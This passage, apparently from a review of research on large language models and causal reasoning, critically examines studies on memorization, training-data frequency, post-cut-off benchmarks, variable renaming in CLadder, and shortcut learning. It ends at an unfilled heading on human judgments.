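Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues (2025), in *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks*, extended the method to causal graphs. One of them is Amit Sharma, Kıcıman's co-author. Similar probes already existed for data tables, such as those in *Elephants Never Forget* (2024) by Sebastian Bordt, Harsha Nori and Rich Caruana. Srivastava and colleagues tested GPT-4 on six graphs from BNLearn, a repository of standard examples from the 1990s, with three kinds of prompt:

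- The prompt gives the graph's name and some of its variables, and asks for the other variables.
- The prompt gives the name, all the variables and some of the arrows, and asks for the other arrows.
- The prompt gives the name and a piece of the graph, and asks for everything else.

A typical prompt named the data set, listed what GPT-4 was allowed to see, and ended with "Give me the remaining nodes" and an instruction about format. Prompts revealed anywhere from none to three quarters of the variables or arrows. The table gives the results when they revealed none, so GPT-4 had only the data set's name when listing variables, and only the name and the variables when listing arrows. The figures are F1 scores, which combine the share of the model's answers that are correct with the share of the correct answers that it gives, and a perfect list scores 1.

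| Graph | Listing the variables | Listing the arrows |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Asia | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Earthquake | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Child | 1.00 | 0.44 |
| Alarm | 1.00 | 0.49 |
| Insurance | 0.06 | 0.36 |

The perfect scores for the variables in Child and Alarm are strong evidence of memorization, because nobody could deduce a list of variables from a one-word name. The perfect scores for arrows are weaker evidence. In Earthquake, the example with the burglar alarm and the two neighbours, anyone who sees the variables can guess that an earthquake sets off the alarm. Listing the arrows among known variables is also the benchmark task itself, so a high score could come from memory of the graph or from general knowledge. With Insurance, GPT-4 could name almost none of the variables, but when given them it scored 0.36 on the arrows, probably in part by using the variables' meanings.

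Low scores are even harder to interpret. GPT-4 listed every variable in Child when given only the name, but it scored 0.11 when the prompt also included a quarter of the variables and 0.06 when it included half. GPT-4 had evidently memorized the list, so the low scores must come from how it handled the longer prompts. A researcher who tried only those prompts would have wrongly concluded that GPT-4 had not seen Child before.

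Srivastava and colleagues then collected four graphs from recent science, all published after the 2021 cut-off of the GPT-4 version they used. Two describe the course of COVID-19, one relates Alzheimer's disease to brain scans, and one concerns delays on Swedish buses. On the probe, GPT-4 could name hardly any of the variables, and it scored zero on the arrows of all four graphs, however many arrows the prompt gave away. But when the researchers used a different method, which builds a graph outward from one variable at a time, GPT-4 scored 0.60 on the smaller COVID-19 graph and 0.56 on the Alzheimer's graph. It found nearly half of the Alzheimer's arrows, and about two thirds of the arrows it drew were right. GPT-4 therefore had some idea how the variables in those two graphs were related, despite scoring zero on the probe. It may have scored zero because it had not memorized the graphs,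 or because it responded badly to the prompt.

GPT-4 scored 0.93 with the same method on Asia, a graph of similar size to the Alzheimer's one. Memorization of Asia is a likely reason for the gap, but the Alzheimer's graph is also harder. Five specialists each drew a version and disagreed substantially, and the final graph keeps every arrow that at least two of them included. Srivastava and colleagues also tested GPT-4 Turbo, which was trained after the graphs were public and whose training data may include them. Its scores were about the same, better on Alzheimer's and slightly worse on COVID-19. The researchers think the graphs appear too rarely in the training text for a model to memorize them.

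GPT-4's general knowledge was still useful. Srivastava and colleagues gave a conventional causal discovery algorithm GPT-4's arrows as a starting point, and the algorithm used simulated data to complete the graph. Together they scored 0.73 on the Alzheimer's graph, compared with 0.56 for GPT-4 alone and 0.55 for the best purely statistical method.

### Counting causal statements in training text

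For a few models, researchers can look at the training text. Feng and colleagues used OLMo-7B-Instruct (2024), which was trained on a public collection called Dolma, and BLOOM-7B1 (2022), which was trained on another called ROOTS. Both models are small and old by current standards. Search tools exist for both collections, so researchers can count how often a phrase occurs.

The exact phrase "smoking causes lung cancer" occurs 13,652 times in Dolma, while the reverse, "lung cancer causes smoking", occurs 99 times, and some of those may be denials. Across the relations Feng and colleagues checked, exact statements of the correct direction were on average 12 times as common as statements of the wrong one. This supports the parrot argument's assumption that a model can get most causal directions right by following the majority of its training text.

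Feng and colleagues then took thousands of cause-and-effect pairs from ConceptNet and a similar database, CauseNet, and asked the models both "Does X cause Y?" and "Does Y cause X?" for each pair. They grouped the relations by how often each occurs in the training text and compared the groups' average accuracy. The models were generally more accurate on the more frequent groups. For OLMo, the rank correlation between frequency and accuracy was 0.87 on ConceptNet and 0.95 on CauseNet, where 1 would mean that every more frequent group was also more accurate. The ordinary correlations, which measure how closely the points follow a straight line, were only 0.50 and 0.38, and BLOOM's was close to zero on CauseNet. Accuracy apparently rises with repetition, but far from proportionally. Because all of these figures compare group averages, they give little indication of how well a relation's frequency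 would predict the answer to a single question.

On six published causal graphs, the models were also less confident of a correct relation when the reverse statement was relatively common in their training text.

These correlations have their own confounder. People write most often about simple, well-known causes, and a model might get those right more often even if it never relied on a stored sentence. To address this, Feng and colleagues trained models further on text containing made-up relations between invented words, at frequencies they chose, and accuracy again rose with the number of mentions. This shows that repetition can produce correct answers, but not that the models answered questions about real causes in the same way, because the planted sentences were their only source of information about the invented words.

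Counting is also inexact, because a search for one fixed phrase misses every paraphrase, while a looser search finds sentences that mean something else. Feng and colleagues searched for "lung cancer", "causes" and "smoking" in that order and found the passage "The causes of lung cancer can be smoking", which is the opposite of the claim they were counting. Embeddings did not solve the problem, because the similarity between "smoking causes lung cancer" and its reverse was 0.99 out of 1. This helps explain why the lookup program that Zečević and colleagues built was poor at telling cause from effect.

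Famous tables should be easier to count than causal statements because their numbers are distinctive. Someone could search Dolma for pages where "81/87" is followed shortly by "192/263". Almost every hit would be a copy of the kidney-stone table, including versions with a different story, such as the Lübeck one about men and women. The search would miss pages that print only percentages or put the successes and totals in separate columns, so the count would be a minimum. It would cover only open collections, but companies that keep their training text secret also take much of it from the web, so a table with many copies in Dolma is very likely in their models' training text too.

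### Questions written after the cut-off

When the training text is secret, the best protection is to use questions written after the training cut-off. Feng and colleagues cite an early example by Angelika Romanou and colleagues (2023), who found that GPT-3 and GPT-4 did worse on causal relations between real events that happened after January 2022 than on earlier ones.

Chi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, built a larger test on the same principle. They distinguish two levels of causal reasoning, unrelated to Pearl's three. *Level-1* reasoning retrieves causal knowledge that the model has stored or that the question contains. *Level-2* reasoning deduces causal knowledge, including knowledge that is new to the model. They hypothesize that language models can do only level-1 reasoning. The distinction is close to the one between recall and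 causal inference, but level 1 also includes finding the answer in a passage supplied with the question, which is not recall.

CausalProbe 2024 uses articles that the BBC and the *Guardian* published between January and April 2024. GPT-3.5 Turbo turned the articles into multiple-choice questions about causes and effects, each with a short background passage. The easy and hard versions each have 3,461 questions. For the hard version, GPT-3.5 Turbo first summarized an article and extracted the real causes and effects, then generated false ones as wrong options.

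Chi and colleagues compared the results with three earlier tests, using four models with cut-offs between September 2021 and August 2023. None of the four is a reasoning model, and all are now old. The table gives the percentage of correct answers without special prompting.

| Test | Source text | LLaMA 2 7B | LLaMA 3 8B | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPA | before 2011 | 75.2 | 93.7 | 94.8 | 99.1 |
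| e-CARE | before 2020 | 68.4 | 77.8 | 81.4 | 86.1 |
| CausalNet | written by ChatGPT | 67.3 | 85.7 | 89.7 | 93.3 |
| CausalProbe, easy | 2024 news | 61.6 | 71.5 | 73.2 | 75.8 |
| CausalProbe, hard | 2024 news | 56.5 | 65.2 | 67.1 | 69.2 |

All four models did worst on CausalProbe, and Chi and colleagues conclude that this is mainly because the text is new. They argue that everyday news contains few technical terms or unfamiliar words, so the questions should not be difficult for other reasons.

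Chi and colleagues' own results suggest that difficulty matters too. The easy and hard versions of their test come from the same articles and are equally new, yet every model scored 5 to 7 points lower on the hard one. That is nearly as large as the drop of 6 to 10 points from e-CARE to the easy version, which they attribute to newness. Three of the four models also scored 7 or 8 points higher on CausalNet than on the older e-CARE, which contradicts their claim that scores fall steadily as tests get newer. They suggest that text written by ChatGPT, such as CausalNet's, may resemble what ChatGPT read in training. If so, the date of a test is a poor measure of how familiar it is to a model.

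Mistakes in the questions explain only a little of the drop. Chi and colleagues gave 20 of the hard questions to 17 volunteers, all with at least a master's degree, who averaged 87%. They then gave 260 hard questions to three volunteers each, and kept the 232 that at least two had answered correctly. Claude 3 Opus scored 73% on those, up from 69% on the full set, while LLaMA 2 scored slightly lower than before. So the questions were harder for the models than for people. To show that newness caused the drop, they would have needed equally difficult questions about old news.

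In a third version, questions could have several correct options. The models often missed some of the correct options but seldom chose a false one. Claude 3 Opus avoided every false option in about 85% of questions, which is better than one would expect if it could only repeat familiar causal claims.

Chi and colleagues acknowledge that even a new article may resemble older ones. A model could use its memory of earlier stories to answer a question about higher interest rates and falling house prices in 2024.

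Chi and colleagues tried to confirm that the text in CausalProbe was new to the models with a method called Min-K% Prob, which looks at the words in a text that a model finds least likely. It assumes that a text the model has read will contain fewer very unlikely words than one it has not. For LLaMA 3, the least likely tenth of the words averaged 16.6 on COPA and 9.0 on the easy version of CausalProbe, where higher means less likely. By the method's assumption, this suggests that COPA is less familiar to the model than CausalProbe. Chi and colleagues interpret lower values as a sign that a text is new, which contradicts their description of the method. Long, ordinary news prose may be more predictable than COPA's short, isolated sentences, which would explain the difference. The articles' dates are much better evidence that they were new.

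### The argument from next-word prediction

Chi and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect language models to be limited to level 1. A model produces text one word or part of a word at a time, predicting each from the ones before it, but the order of words in a sentence often differs from the order of causes and effects. They argue that a model trained this way therefore learns common causal phrases and has trouble with the causal relations behind them.

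Word order and causal order do differ, but the conclusion does not follow. A model can predict a word from the words before it without treating earlier words as causes of later ones. To complete the sentence "The school closed because of the heavy ...", it has to infer a cause from its effect. More generally, the order in which output appears reveals little about the computation that produced it. A program could carry out a back-door adjustment and print the result one digit at a time, just as people can reason about causes and still write one word after another.

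Chi and colleagues are more cautious in places. In one heading they claim only that such models are "not Necessarily Causal", and they allow that a model may still infer the right answer to a complex question if it has read the same relation in many different wordings.

### Fictitious twins

A better comparison would use familiar and unfamiliar questions of equal difficulty. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) come close in *MemoReason* by pairing every factual question with fictitious versions of it. They took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous subjects, such as the Apollo program, and prepared 12 questions on each. They then made ten fictitious versions of every article, replacing the people, places, dates and numbers with invented ones. Rules kept the new versions coherent. For example, if the original mentioned fourteen casualties, nine injured and five dead, the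 new numbers also had to add up.

The questions involve arithmetic, dates and other inferences from the text, not causes specifically. But the study is relevant to recall in general, and its nine models are much more recent than those in most causal tests. They include Claude Sonnet 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-OSS models and two versions of Qwen3.5.

All nine models scored 6.5 to 8.1 percentage points lower on the fictitious versions of reasoning questions whose answers changed along with the names and numbers. Across all questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy fell from 95.7% to 92.3%. Longer reasoning did not remove the gap, which for GPT-OSS-20B was 3.1 points at low effort and 4.4 at both medium and high effort. So the models benefit from familiar material even when the passage contains everything they need. They still answer most of the unfamiliar questions correctly, which is evidence against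 the view that they can only repeat stored answers.

Tighidet and colleagues also tested whether the models were giving the real-world answer from memory instead of reasoning. For the reasoning questions that each model got wrong in the fictitious versions, they counted how often the wrong answer was the correct one for the real article. This happened in only 1.0% to 3.2% of the failures. They conclude that direct recall is not the main cause of the errors.

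This is good evidence about the fictitious versions, but not much evidence about the factual ones. A passage about an invented space programme contains no cues to Apollo, so a model is unlikely to give an answer about Apollo. In the factual version, the stored answer is also the correct one, so a model that recalled it would be right. Recall could therefore account for part of the higher factual score without producing errors that reveal it.

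Two further results fit this explanation. When the correct answer stayed the same in the fictitious version, the change in score was smaller for every model and statistically significant for only three of the nine. Tighidet and colleagues also tested replacing only some of the names and numbers. Accuracy was lowest when they replaced about half, which left real names alongside false statements about them, and partly recovered when they replaced all of them. Memorized facts seem to reduce accuracy most when enough of the original text remains to trigger their recall.

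### Exposure without benefit

If models depended mainly on recall, they should do better on text they were trained on. Lithgow-Serrano, Kanjirangat and Antonucci (2025), in *Causal Understanding by LLMs*, tested this with conclusions from medical research papers. About half of their sentences came from abstracts in The Pile, and the rest came from abstracts published too recently for any of the models to have been trained on them. They used seven small models, including several versions of Pythia and Dolly, and all but one had been trained on The Pile. Each model had to classify sentences as describing a direct cause, a conditional cause, a correlation or no relationship.

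Exposure to the sentences during training made almost no difference to accuracy. For the models trained on The Pile, accuracy on the old and new sentences differed by less than 1.5 percentage points. In a second task, the models chose between an original sentence and paraphrases of it, and picked the original 24.8% of the time, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Lithgow-Serrano and colleagues conclude that the models lack a structured representation of causes, and that more exposure to causal text would not help.

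The result is weaker than it looks, because most of the models could not do the task. Scores on the classification ranged from 17.5% to 32.8%, and guessing would give 25% there too. If a model cannot follow the instructions, having memorized a sentence will not improve its score. The Pile also contained the sentences without their labels, so training on it did not show the models the answers. The models may not have memorized the sentences either, since Lithgow-Serrano and colleagues cite research suggesting that reliable memorization takes more than 100 repetitions.

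*Do LLMs Act as Repositories of Causal Knowledge?* (Huntington-Klein and Murray, 2024) used stronger models and a case where some of the answers had been in print for decades. The Coronary Drug Project was a large drug trial in men who had survived a heart attack. In the placebo group, death rates differed by 13.1 percentage points between men who took their pills as directed and men who did not. The pills contained no drug, so the difference must have come from confounders, such as the men's health at the start. In 1980, the original researchers adjusted for a list of confounders, but this only reduced the gap to 9.4 points. Later studies used better methods and a revised list, and reduced it to 2.5 points.

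Huntington-Klein and Murray asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview, an early reasoning model, whether each of 172 variables was a confounder. The variables included confounders from the 1980 study and from studies published in 2016 and 2024, as well as 60 variables that were very unlikely to matter. They also asked indirectly, with separate questions about whether each variable was related to taking the medication and whether it was related to dying.

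When asked directly, the models called 59% to 72% of the variables confounders, and did so only slightly more often for real confounders than for the others. In the indirect version, they said yes for 82% to 94% of the variables, and o1-preview linked every variable to mortality. Changing only the order of the options affected the answers.

Huntington-Klein and Murray stress that the models did this badly even though the correct answers were in their training text. When they asked GPT-4o and Claude about the trial by name, both located the problem in the placebo group and mentioned many of the confounders from 1980. This shows that the training text included the 1980 study or something about it, but not that it included the later studies. When asked directly, the models recognized most of the 1980 confounders. They did worst on variables added in 2016, which only GPT-4o called confounders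 at least half the time. One would expect this pattern from recall, though the 1980 list may also contain the more obvious risk factors.

The wording of the prompt may matter even more. The prompt described patients who had been told to take "a certain medication X". Huntington-Klein and Murray deliberately left out the name of the trial, the Coronary Drug Project, because a researcher with a new drug has no published list of confounders to refer to. Without the name, the models had little to connect the question with what they had read about the trial. A model can have read an answer and still not use it, so finding a table in the training text does not prove that the model recalled it. A failed probe also does not prove that the table was absent, because another prompt might have brought it out.

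## Experiments that change the names and keep the problem

Renaming the variables in a question can test for recall even when nobody knows what the training text contained, because the correct answer should stay the same. Suppose a question about an imaginary population states which variables influence which and gives the relevant probabilities. The answer worked out from that information is the same whether the variables are called smoking and cancer or X1 and X2, but a model that relies on what it has read about smoking can't use it once the question no longer mentions smoking.

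*Caliper* (Yu and Zhou, 2026) formalizes the idea as R(q) = R(T(q)), where R is a reasoner that uses only the causal model and the query, q is a question, and T(q) is the same question with new names. The equation holds only if the question contains all the necessary information and the renaming preserves it. Otherwise, a lower score after renaming may have nothing to do with recall.

### How CLadder works

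Most of these experiments use CLadder, a collection of about 10,000 computer-generated yes/no questions that Zhijing Jin and colleagues released in 2023. *RE-IMAGINE* (2025) lists four parts to each question: a causal graph, a query, an engine that calculates the answer, and a template that turns the problem into English. The queries cover all three of Pearl's levels.

The table shows an intervention question from the collection next to a renamed version. The question is shortened from the one reprinted in *From Causal Parrots to Causal Prophets?* (Shrestha, Malberg and Groh, 2025).

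| Original names | Renamed |
|---|---|
| The CEO's decision influences the manager and the director. | X1 influences X2 and X3. |
| The manager's signature and the director both influence whether the employee loses the job. | X2 and X3 both influence X4. |
| The CEO decides to fire in 26% of cases. | X1 occurs in 26% of cases. |
| When the CEO decides to fire, the employee loses the job in 81% of cases if the manager signs and 43% if not. | With X1, X4 occurs in 81% of cases if X2 occurs and 43% if not. |
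| When the CEO decides not to fire, the figures are 98% and 63%. | Without X1, the figures are 98% and 63%. |
| Does the manager's signature lower the chance that the employee loses the job? | Does X2 lower the chance of X4? |

The CEO's decision is a confounder, because it influences the manager directly and the employee through the director. Back-door adjustment gives:

Signature: 0.26 × 81% + 0.74 × 98% = 93.6%

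No signature: 0.26 × 43% + 0.74 × 63% = 57.8%

The signature raises the chance by about 36 percentage points, so the answer is no in both versions. The printed solution swaps the weights and gets 38 points, but any weights would give the same answer, because the signature raises the chance whatever the CEO decides. Even quite bad reasoning can therefore produce the right answer to a yes/no question about the direction of an effect.

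CLadder questions come in commonsense, anti-commonsense and nonsense versions. Shrestha and colleagues illustrate them with a question about smoking mothers and infant mortality. The anti-commonsense version replaces infant mortality with ice cream sales, and the nonsense version is about "lkjh" and "cdre". In all three, the first property has a probability of 87%, and the outcome has a probability of 31% with that property and 54% without it. The question is whether the outcome is less likely than not overall, so a model should calculate 0.87 × 31% + 0.13 × 54% = 34% and answer yes.

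In the "commonsense" questions, the names and the graph match common sense, but the numbers may not. In this example, infant mortality is lower when the mother smokes. In the other, the employee is less likely to lose the job when the CEO decides to fire. Real-world knowledge can therefore mislead a model even on these questions.

In 2023, GPT-4 answered 62% of CLadder's questions correctly, or 70% when the prompt guided it through the steps of a causal analysis. Guessing would give about 50%. The scores were almost the same when the questions used nonsense words.

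### The Caliper experiment

Yu and Zhou found a larger effect. They took 1,500 commonsense questions from CLadder, 500 for each of Pearl's levels, and replaced the variable names with X1, X2 and so on. They tested five small models of 3.8 to 14 billion parameters: Phi-3-mini, Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and two sizes of Qwen2.5. They counted as each model's answer whichever of "yes" and "no" it gave the higher probability as its first word, so the models did not write out any working. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers.

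| Type of question | Original names | Placeholders |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | 50.8 | 51.2 |
| Intervention | 61.8 | 54.2 |
| Counterfactual | 56.0 | 53.4 |

All five models did worse on the renamed intervention questions, by 6.2 to 9.8 percentage points. The drop was largest (10.7 points, from 72.0% to 61.3%) for questions about the average effect of a treatment, such as whether doing X makes Y more likely. Yu and Zhou point out that these questions most resemble the claims a model could have memorized, such as "smoking causes cancer".

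The results also varied by topic. Accuracy on intervention questions fell by 21.3 points for vaccines, 16.7 for obesity and 12.1 for smoking, but rose by 8.8 for water. It also rose by 4.2 points for stories labelled "simpson", but results differed too much between models for that rise to be meaningful. When Yu and Zhou repeated the test on CLadder's nonsense questions, whose original names were already meaningless, the average drop was close to zero.

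They then tested nine larger models, including Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-V3.2, but none from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. They also added the 274 multiple-choice questions in CRASS, which ask what would have happened if something had been different, and 1,000 from e-CARE, one of the older tests that Chi and colleagues used. The figures below are the percentages of correct answers before and after renaming. The small models' averages for CRASS and e-CARE leave out Qwen2.5-7B, which gave the same answer every time.

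| | CLadder interventions | CRASS | e-CARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small models | 61.8 → 54.2 | 74.8 → 47.8 | 68.3 → 57.2 |
| Larger models | 64.2 → 57.5 | 91.6 → 62.0 | 81.1 → 63.0 |
| Hermes-3-405B alone | 66.0 → 66.8 | 90.9 → 57.7 | 82.8 → 64.0 |
| Guessing | 50 | 25 | 50 |

Hermes-3-405B, Nous Research's fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1, was the only model that did not do worse when the names in CLadder questions were changed. Yu and Zhou suspect that its unusual training affected how it handled the yes/no format, since its scores fell as much as the other models' did on CRASS and e-CARE. Excluding cases where a model kept repeating one answer, scores fell in 39 of 40 combinations of model and test. Yu and Zhou conclude that the models show "little evidence of structural causal reasoning" without familiar names.

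### Problems with the renamed questions

Yu and Zhou say the absence of a drop on observation questions rules out the possibility that placeholders simply make any question harder. But the small models were already guessing on these questions, averaging 50.8%, so they had no accuracy to lose. They had none to lose on the nonsense questions either. Qwen2.5-7B answered "no" to every intervention question in that set, Mistral 7B answered "yes" to 92% of them, and the other three models scored near chance. Scores could fall only where the models had been doing better than guessing, and they had done best on treatment effects.

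The pattern by topic is also less clear than Yu and Zhou suggest when they describe the topics with the largest drops as ones about which people have strong real-world beliefs. One of these topics, with a drop of 18.5 points, is penguins. In the penguin question that Shrestha and colleagues reprint, someone's choice between the stairs and the elevator affects whether a penguin is happy and whether it survives. A model is unlikely to have read much about this. Taxes, about which people do have strong beliefs, are among the topics with no drop. The 500 intervention questions were spread over a few dozen stories, so most topics must have had few questions.

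The renaming also damaged some questions. One of the examples Yu and Zhou print is about patients who either were or were not assigned to a drug treatment. Of those assigned, 59% took all their drugs and 29% had freckles, compared with 18% and 30% of those not assigned. The question is whether taking the drugs increases the chance of freckles. If assignment can affect freckles only through the drugs people take, and nothing influences both assignment and freckles, one can estimate the effect by dividing the difference in freckles by the difference in drug-taking:

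(0.29 − 0.30) / (0.59 − 0.18) = −0.02

So the answer is no. Qwen2.5-14B answered no to the original with 99.5% confidence and yes to the renamed version with 53% confidence. But in the renamed version, freckles are labeled X3 in the data, while the question asks about X2, which stands for the word "treatment". Because the question changed too, the different answer is not evidence about reasoning. Neither version, as printed, mentions the causal graph, which is needed to tell that the division is appropriate. The model's near-certainty about the original probably came from how implausible it is that a drug would cause freckles, as Yu and Zhou suggest, and the example supports them on that point.

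In another example, the data still refer to people who "drink coffee", but the question asks about "X2 coffee". Yu and Zhou acknowledge that the renaming sometimes produces awkward grammar. They argue that this can't be the main cause of the drop, because the drop depends on the type of question and the topic. But variable names such as "drinking" belong to particular stories, so the awkwardness would also depend on the topic. They chose their printed examples for the largest falls in confidence, and the renaming may have damaged other questions less.

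Renaming causes a more serious problem in CRASS and e-CARE because their questions contain no graph or probabilities. Suppose a question says that a pan fell on a man's foot and asks whether his toe broke or the soup boiled over. After renaming, it says that an X1 fell on an X2's X3 and asks whether his X4 broke or the X5 boiled over. A person would struggle with this too, because the question relies on knowing what pans and toes are. In e-CARE, 21% of previously correct answers became wrong when renaming replaced at most two nouns, but 37% did when it replaced eight or more. Yu and Zhou interpret this as greater dependence on words, but we would also expect it if each missing noun removes information. They did not test people on the renamed questions.

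On CLadder, most of the tested models did a little better than chance on intervention questions when they had to answer immediately, and at least part of that success depended on the names. This is consistent with recall, but it is little evidence of how a model would perform if it were allowed to do the calculation.

### When models can write out their working

Few people could do a back-door adjustment in their heads and answer with a single word. Yu and Zhou also tried a prompt that asked the small models to identify the graph, choose an adjustment and compute the answer. Almost half the responses contained no usable answer, but Yu and Zhou had limited each response to 256 tokens, or roughly 200 words, and many of the models probably ran out of space.

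Shrestha and colleagues gave their models more freedom in how to answer. The prompt only asked for a yes or no at the end, so the models could write out a calculation first. For the questions, they took 1,000 commonsense ones from CLadder, had GPT-4o write new anti-commonsense and nonsense versions, and checked these by hand. They tested 13 models from 2023 to early 2025, including the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek R1. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for six of them and the average for all 13.

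| Model | Commonsense | Anti-commonsense | Nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.9 | 58.6 | 53.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 79.7 | 79.0 | 77.1 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 81.2 | 81.5 | 80.1 |
| GPT-4o | 84.3 | 82.4 | 79.3 |
| o3-mini | 86.3 | 86.9 | 87.1 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 89.1 | 88.2 | 86.9 |
| Average of all 13 | 77.3 | 75.9 | 74.2 |

Llama 3.1 8B did much worse with unfamiliar names, but most of the larger models lost only a few points, and o3-mini lost none. Shrestha and colleagues suggest that causal reasoning about unfamiliar structures may emerge as models get larger.

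When DeepSeek V3 had to answer with its first word, its score on intervention questions fell from 65.0% to 54.8% after renaming. When it could write out its working, it scored 87.3% with meaningful names and 86.3% with nonsense words. The two sets of questions differed. About half of Yu and Zhou's intervention questions asked which method of analysis to use, and Shrestha and colleagues left these out because they require no calculation. They also renamed only the cause and the outcome, so words such as "infants" stayed. Still, the gap shrank from about 10 points to 1, which suggests that much of the drop *Caliper* measured came from making the models answer at once.

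Shrestha and colleagues also classified 100 wrong answers from GPT-4o and 100 from the smaller GPT-4o mini. GPT-4o misunderstood the question in 42 cases, used the wrong formula in 27, and relied on intuition instead of calculating in 23. GPT-4o mini relied on intuition in 40. These errors look more like mistakes in statistical reasoning than recitation of memorized facts. Counterfactual questions were the hardest, and GPT-4o scored 70% on the commonsense ones. When GPT-4o could write a program using DoWhy, a software library for causal inference, its overall score rose to 92.5% on commonsense questions and 89.6% on nonsense ones.

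DeepSeek R1 is the only reasoning model that Yu and Zhou tested. Renaming lowered its score by 3.2 points on CLadder, 15.7 on CRASS and 15.1 on e-CARE, less than the average drops for the larger models without reasoning training. About a fifth of its responses had no usable answer, but its scores fell whether or not Yu and Zhou counted those responses. The drop may have been smaller on CLadder than on CRASS because CLadder questions contain the numbers needed to work out the answer step by step, while renaming removes nouns from CRASS questions that the model can't recover by reasoning.

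The most recent results on CLadder show no gap between commonsense questions and the other kinds. Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, tested GPT-5.5 with medium reasoning effort on more than 10,000 questions of each kind. It scored 94.1% on nonsense questions, 95.2% on anti-commonsense ones, and 94.2% and 94.5% on two commonsense sets. The effects in one commonsense set run in the opposite direction to those in the other, so for a given story, at most one direction can agree with what the model has read about the real world. GPT-5.5's similarly high scores on both sets are therefore strong evidence that it was not answering from remembered facts about the topics.

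### Shortcuts that survive renaming

A model can pass a renaming test without causal inference if it has learned a shortcut that does not depend on the names. This risk was already visible in Corr2Cause, a dataset that uses only letters as variable names. *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the dataset to test whether models can infer causes from statements about correlation.

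In one such problem, A and B might both be correlated with C but not with each other, with no other variables present. Under the usual assumptions, the only causal graph that fits has arrows from A and B to C, so the claim "A directly causes C" follows. If A and B were instead correlated with each other, but independent among cases with the same value of C, three graphs would fit. A could cause B through C, B could cause A through C, or C could cause both, so the claim would not follow. The program behind Corr2Cause goes through every graph with two to six variables and accepts a claim only if it holds in all the graphs that fit.

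In 2023, GPT-4 had an F1 score of only 29 out of 100 on this task, while random answers scored 20. Jin and colleagues trained smaller models on more than 200,000 of these problems, and the best one, a version of RoBERTa, scored 95. When they reversed the alphabet in the test questions, so that A became Z and B became Y, RoBERTa's score fell to 68. When they reworded the claims instead, it fell to 55. Another model, GPT2-Large, fell from 94 to 32 when the letters changed. Real-world knowledge can't explain these drops, since the letters never meant anything. The models had apparently learned patterns in how the training questions were written.

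In *Prompting Strategies for Enabling Large Language Models to Infer Causation from Correlation* (2024), Sgouritsa, Aglietti and colleagues divided each Corr2Cause problem into smaller questions that followed the steps of a standard causal discovery algorithm. This improved the scores of five models, and the improvement held when the variable names changed.

Clarke and colleagues argue that CLadder has a shortcut problem too. They trained a random forest, a simple statistical model made of many decision trees, on features such as the length of a question, certain phrases, and the first, second and last percentages. It got 87% of the questions right without any representation of the causal graph. For many questions about treatment effects, comparing the first two percentages is enough. In the CEO example, the original text gives 43% without the manager's signature and then 81% with it, which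 suggests the right answer. For "collider bias" questions, the correct answer depends only on whether the question asks if X affects Y or if X does not affect Y. Both shortcuts work equally well with nonsense names.

Models may have learned such patterns, because copies of CLadder have been online since 2023. Shrestha and colleagues found no sign that their models could reproduce its questions, but a model could learn the patterns without memorizing specific questions. Clarke and colleagues generated 9,866 new questions for their main tests, which prevents recall of the old ones but not the use of patterns common to all the program's questions. Small models that had probably not been trained on CLadder scored 52% to 64% on these new questions, and all exceeded 80% after training on 2,000 examples.

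They conclude that shortcuts are the most likely explanation for the high scores of recent models. Their own results for individual question types cast doubt on this:

| Question type | Random forest | GPT-5.5, no reasoning | GPT-5.5, reasoning | GPT-5.6 Sol, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average treatment effect | 96.8 | 96.2 | 99.6 | 99.1 |
| Collider bias | 100.0 | 56.9 | 94.5 | 69.7 |
| Choice of method (74 questions) | 62.2 | 82.4 | 92.4 | 92.4 |
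| Counterfactuals with fixed rules | 48.6 | 70.1 | 94.0 | 93.4 |
| All questions | 86.8 | 81.4 | 94.7 | 93.5 |

The language models' strengths and weaknesses differ from the random forest's, which suggests that they don't rely on the same patterns. GPT-5.6 Sol misses almost a third of the collider-bias questions, even though these have the easiest shortcut. Both models get more than 90% on counterfactuals with fixed rules, where the random forest does no better than guessing. GPT-5.5 also gains 13 points overall when it can reason first, and applying a memorized trick should take little reasoning. The models could have learned other patterns that the random forest missed, but the ones Clarke and colleagues identified do not account for these scores.

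The "choice of method" questions, which are especially relevant to Simpson's paradox, ask whether to compare the overall figures or the figures within each level of a third variable. The 2023 version of GPT-4 got 38% of them right, while GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol got 92% with reasoning. There are too few questions for precise comparisons, but the improvement is too large to be chance.

Clarke and colleagues also removed parts of the questions. Taking out the background and the description of the causal graph lowered the accuracy of five recent models by only 0.6 to 4.2 points. When they removed probabilities needed for the calculation, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. The researchers take this as evidence that the models were not doing causal inference. But someone with a good grasp of causal inference might also lose few points without the graph. Such a person could guess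 from the success rates within two groups and the size of each group that the question calls for an adjustment, and the direction of an effect is often the same with or without one. Still, the result makes a high CLadder score poor evidence that a model used the graph. The scores without probabilities are harder to explain by a grasp of causal inference, and they suggest that at least some answers came from the wording or the story.

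GPT-5.2 was also sensitive to small changes in wording. It answered one question correctly in all 100 attempts, but it was wrong almost every time after "hard-working" was shortened to "working", a change that does not affect the calculation.

In their last experiment, Clarke and colleagues used CounterBench, a separate collection of counterfactual questions with abstract names. Every commercial model, including GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning, scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, about what guessing would give. The random forest, trained only on CLadder, scored 79.1%. Clarke and colleagues conclude that the models' success on CLadder does not carry over to similar problems. They may be right, but the same reasoning models had answered more than 90% of CLadder's fixed-rule counterfactuals correctly. The prompt or the answer key may be at fault when models of such different ability all score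 at chance and a method that cannot understand language beats them, so the result needs an independent check.

### Comparison with human judgments

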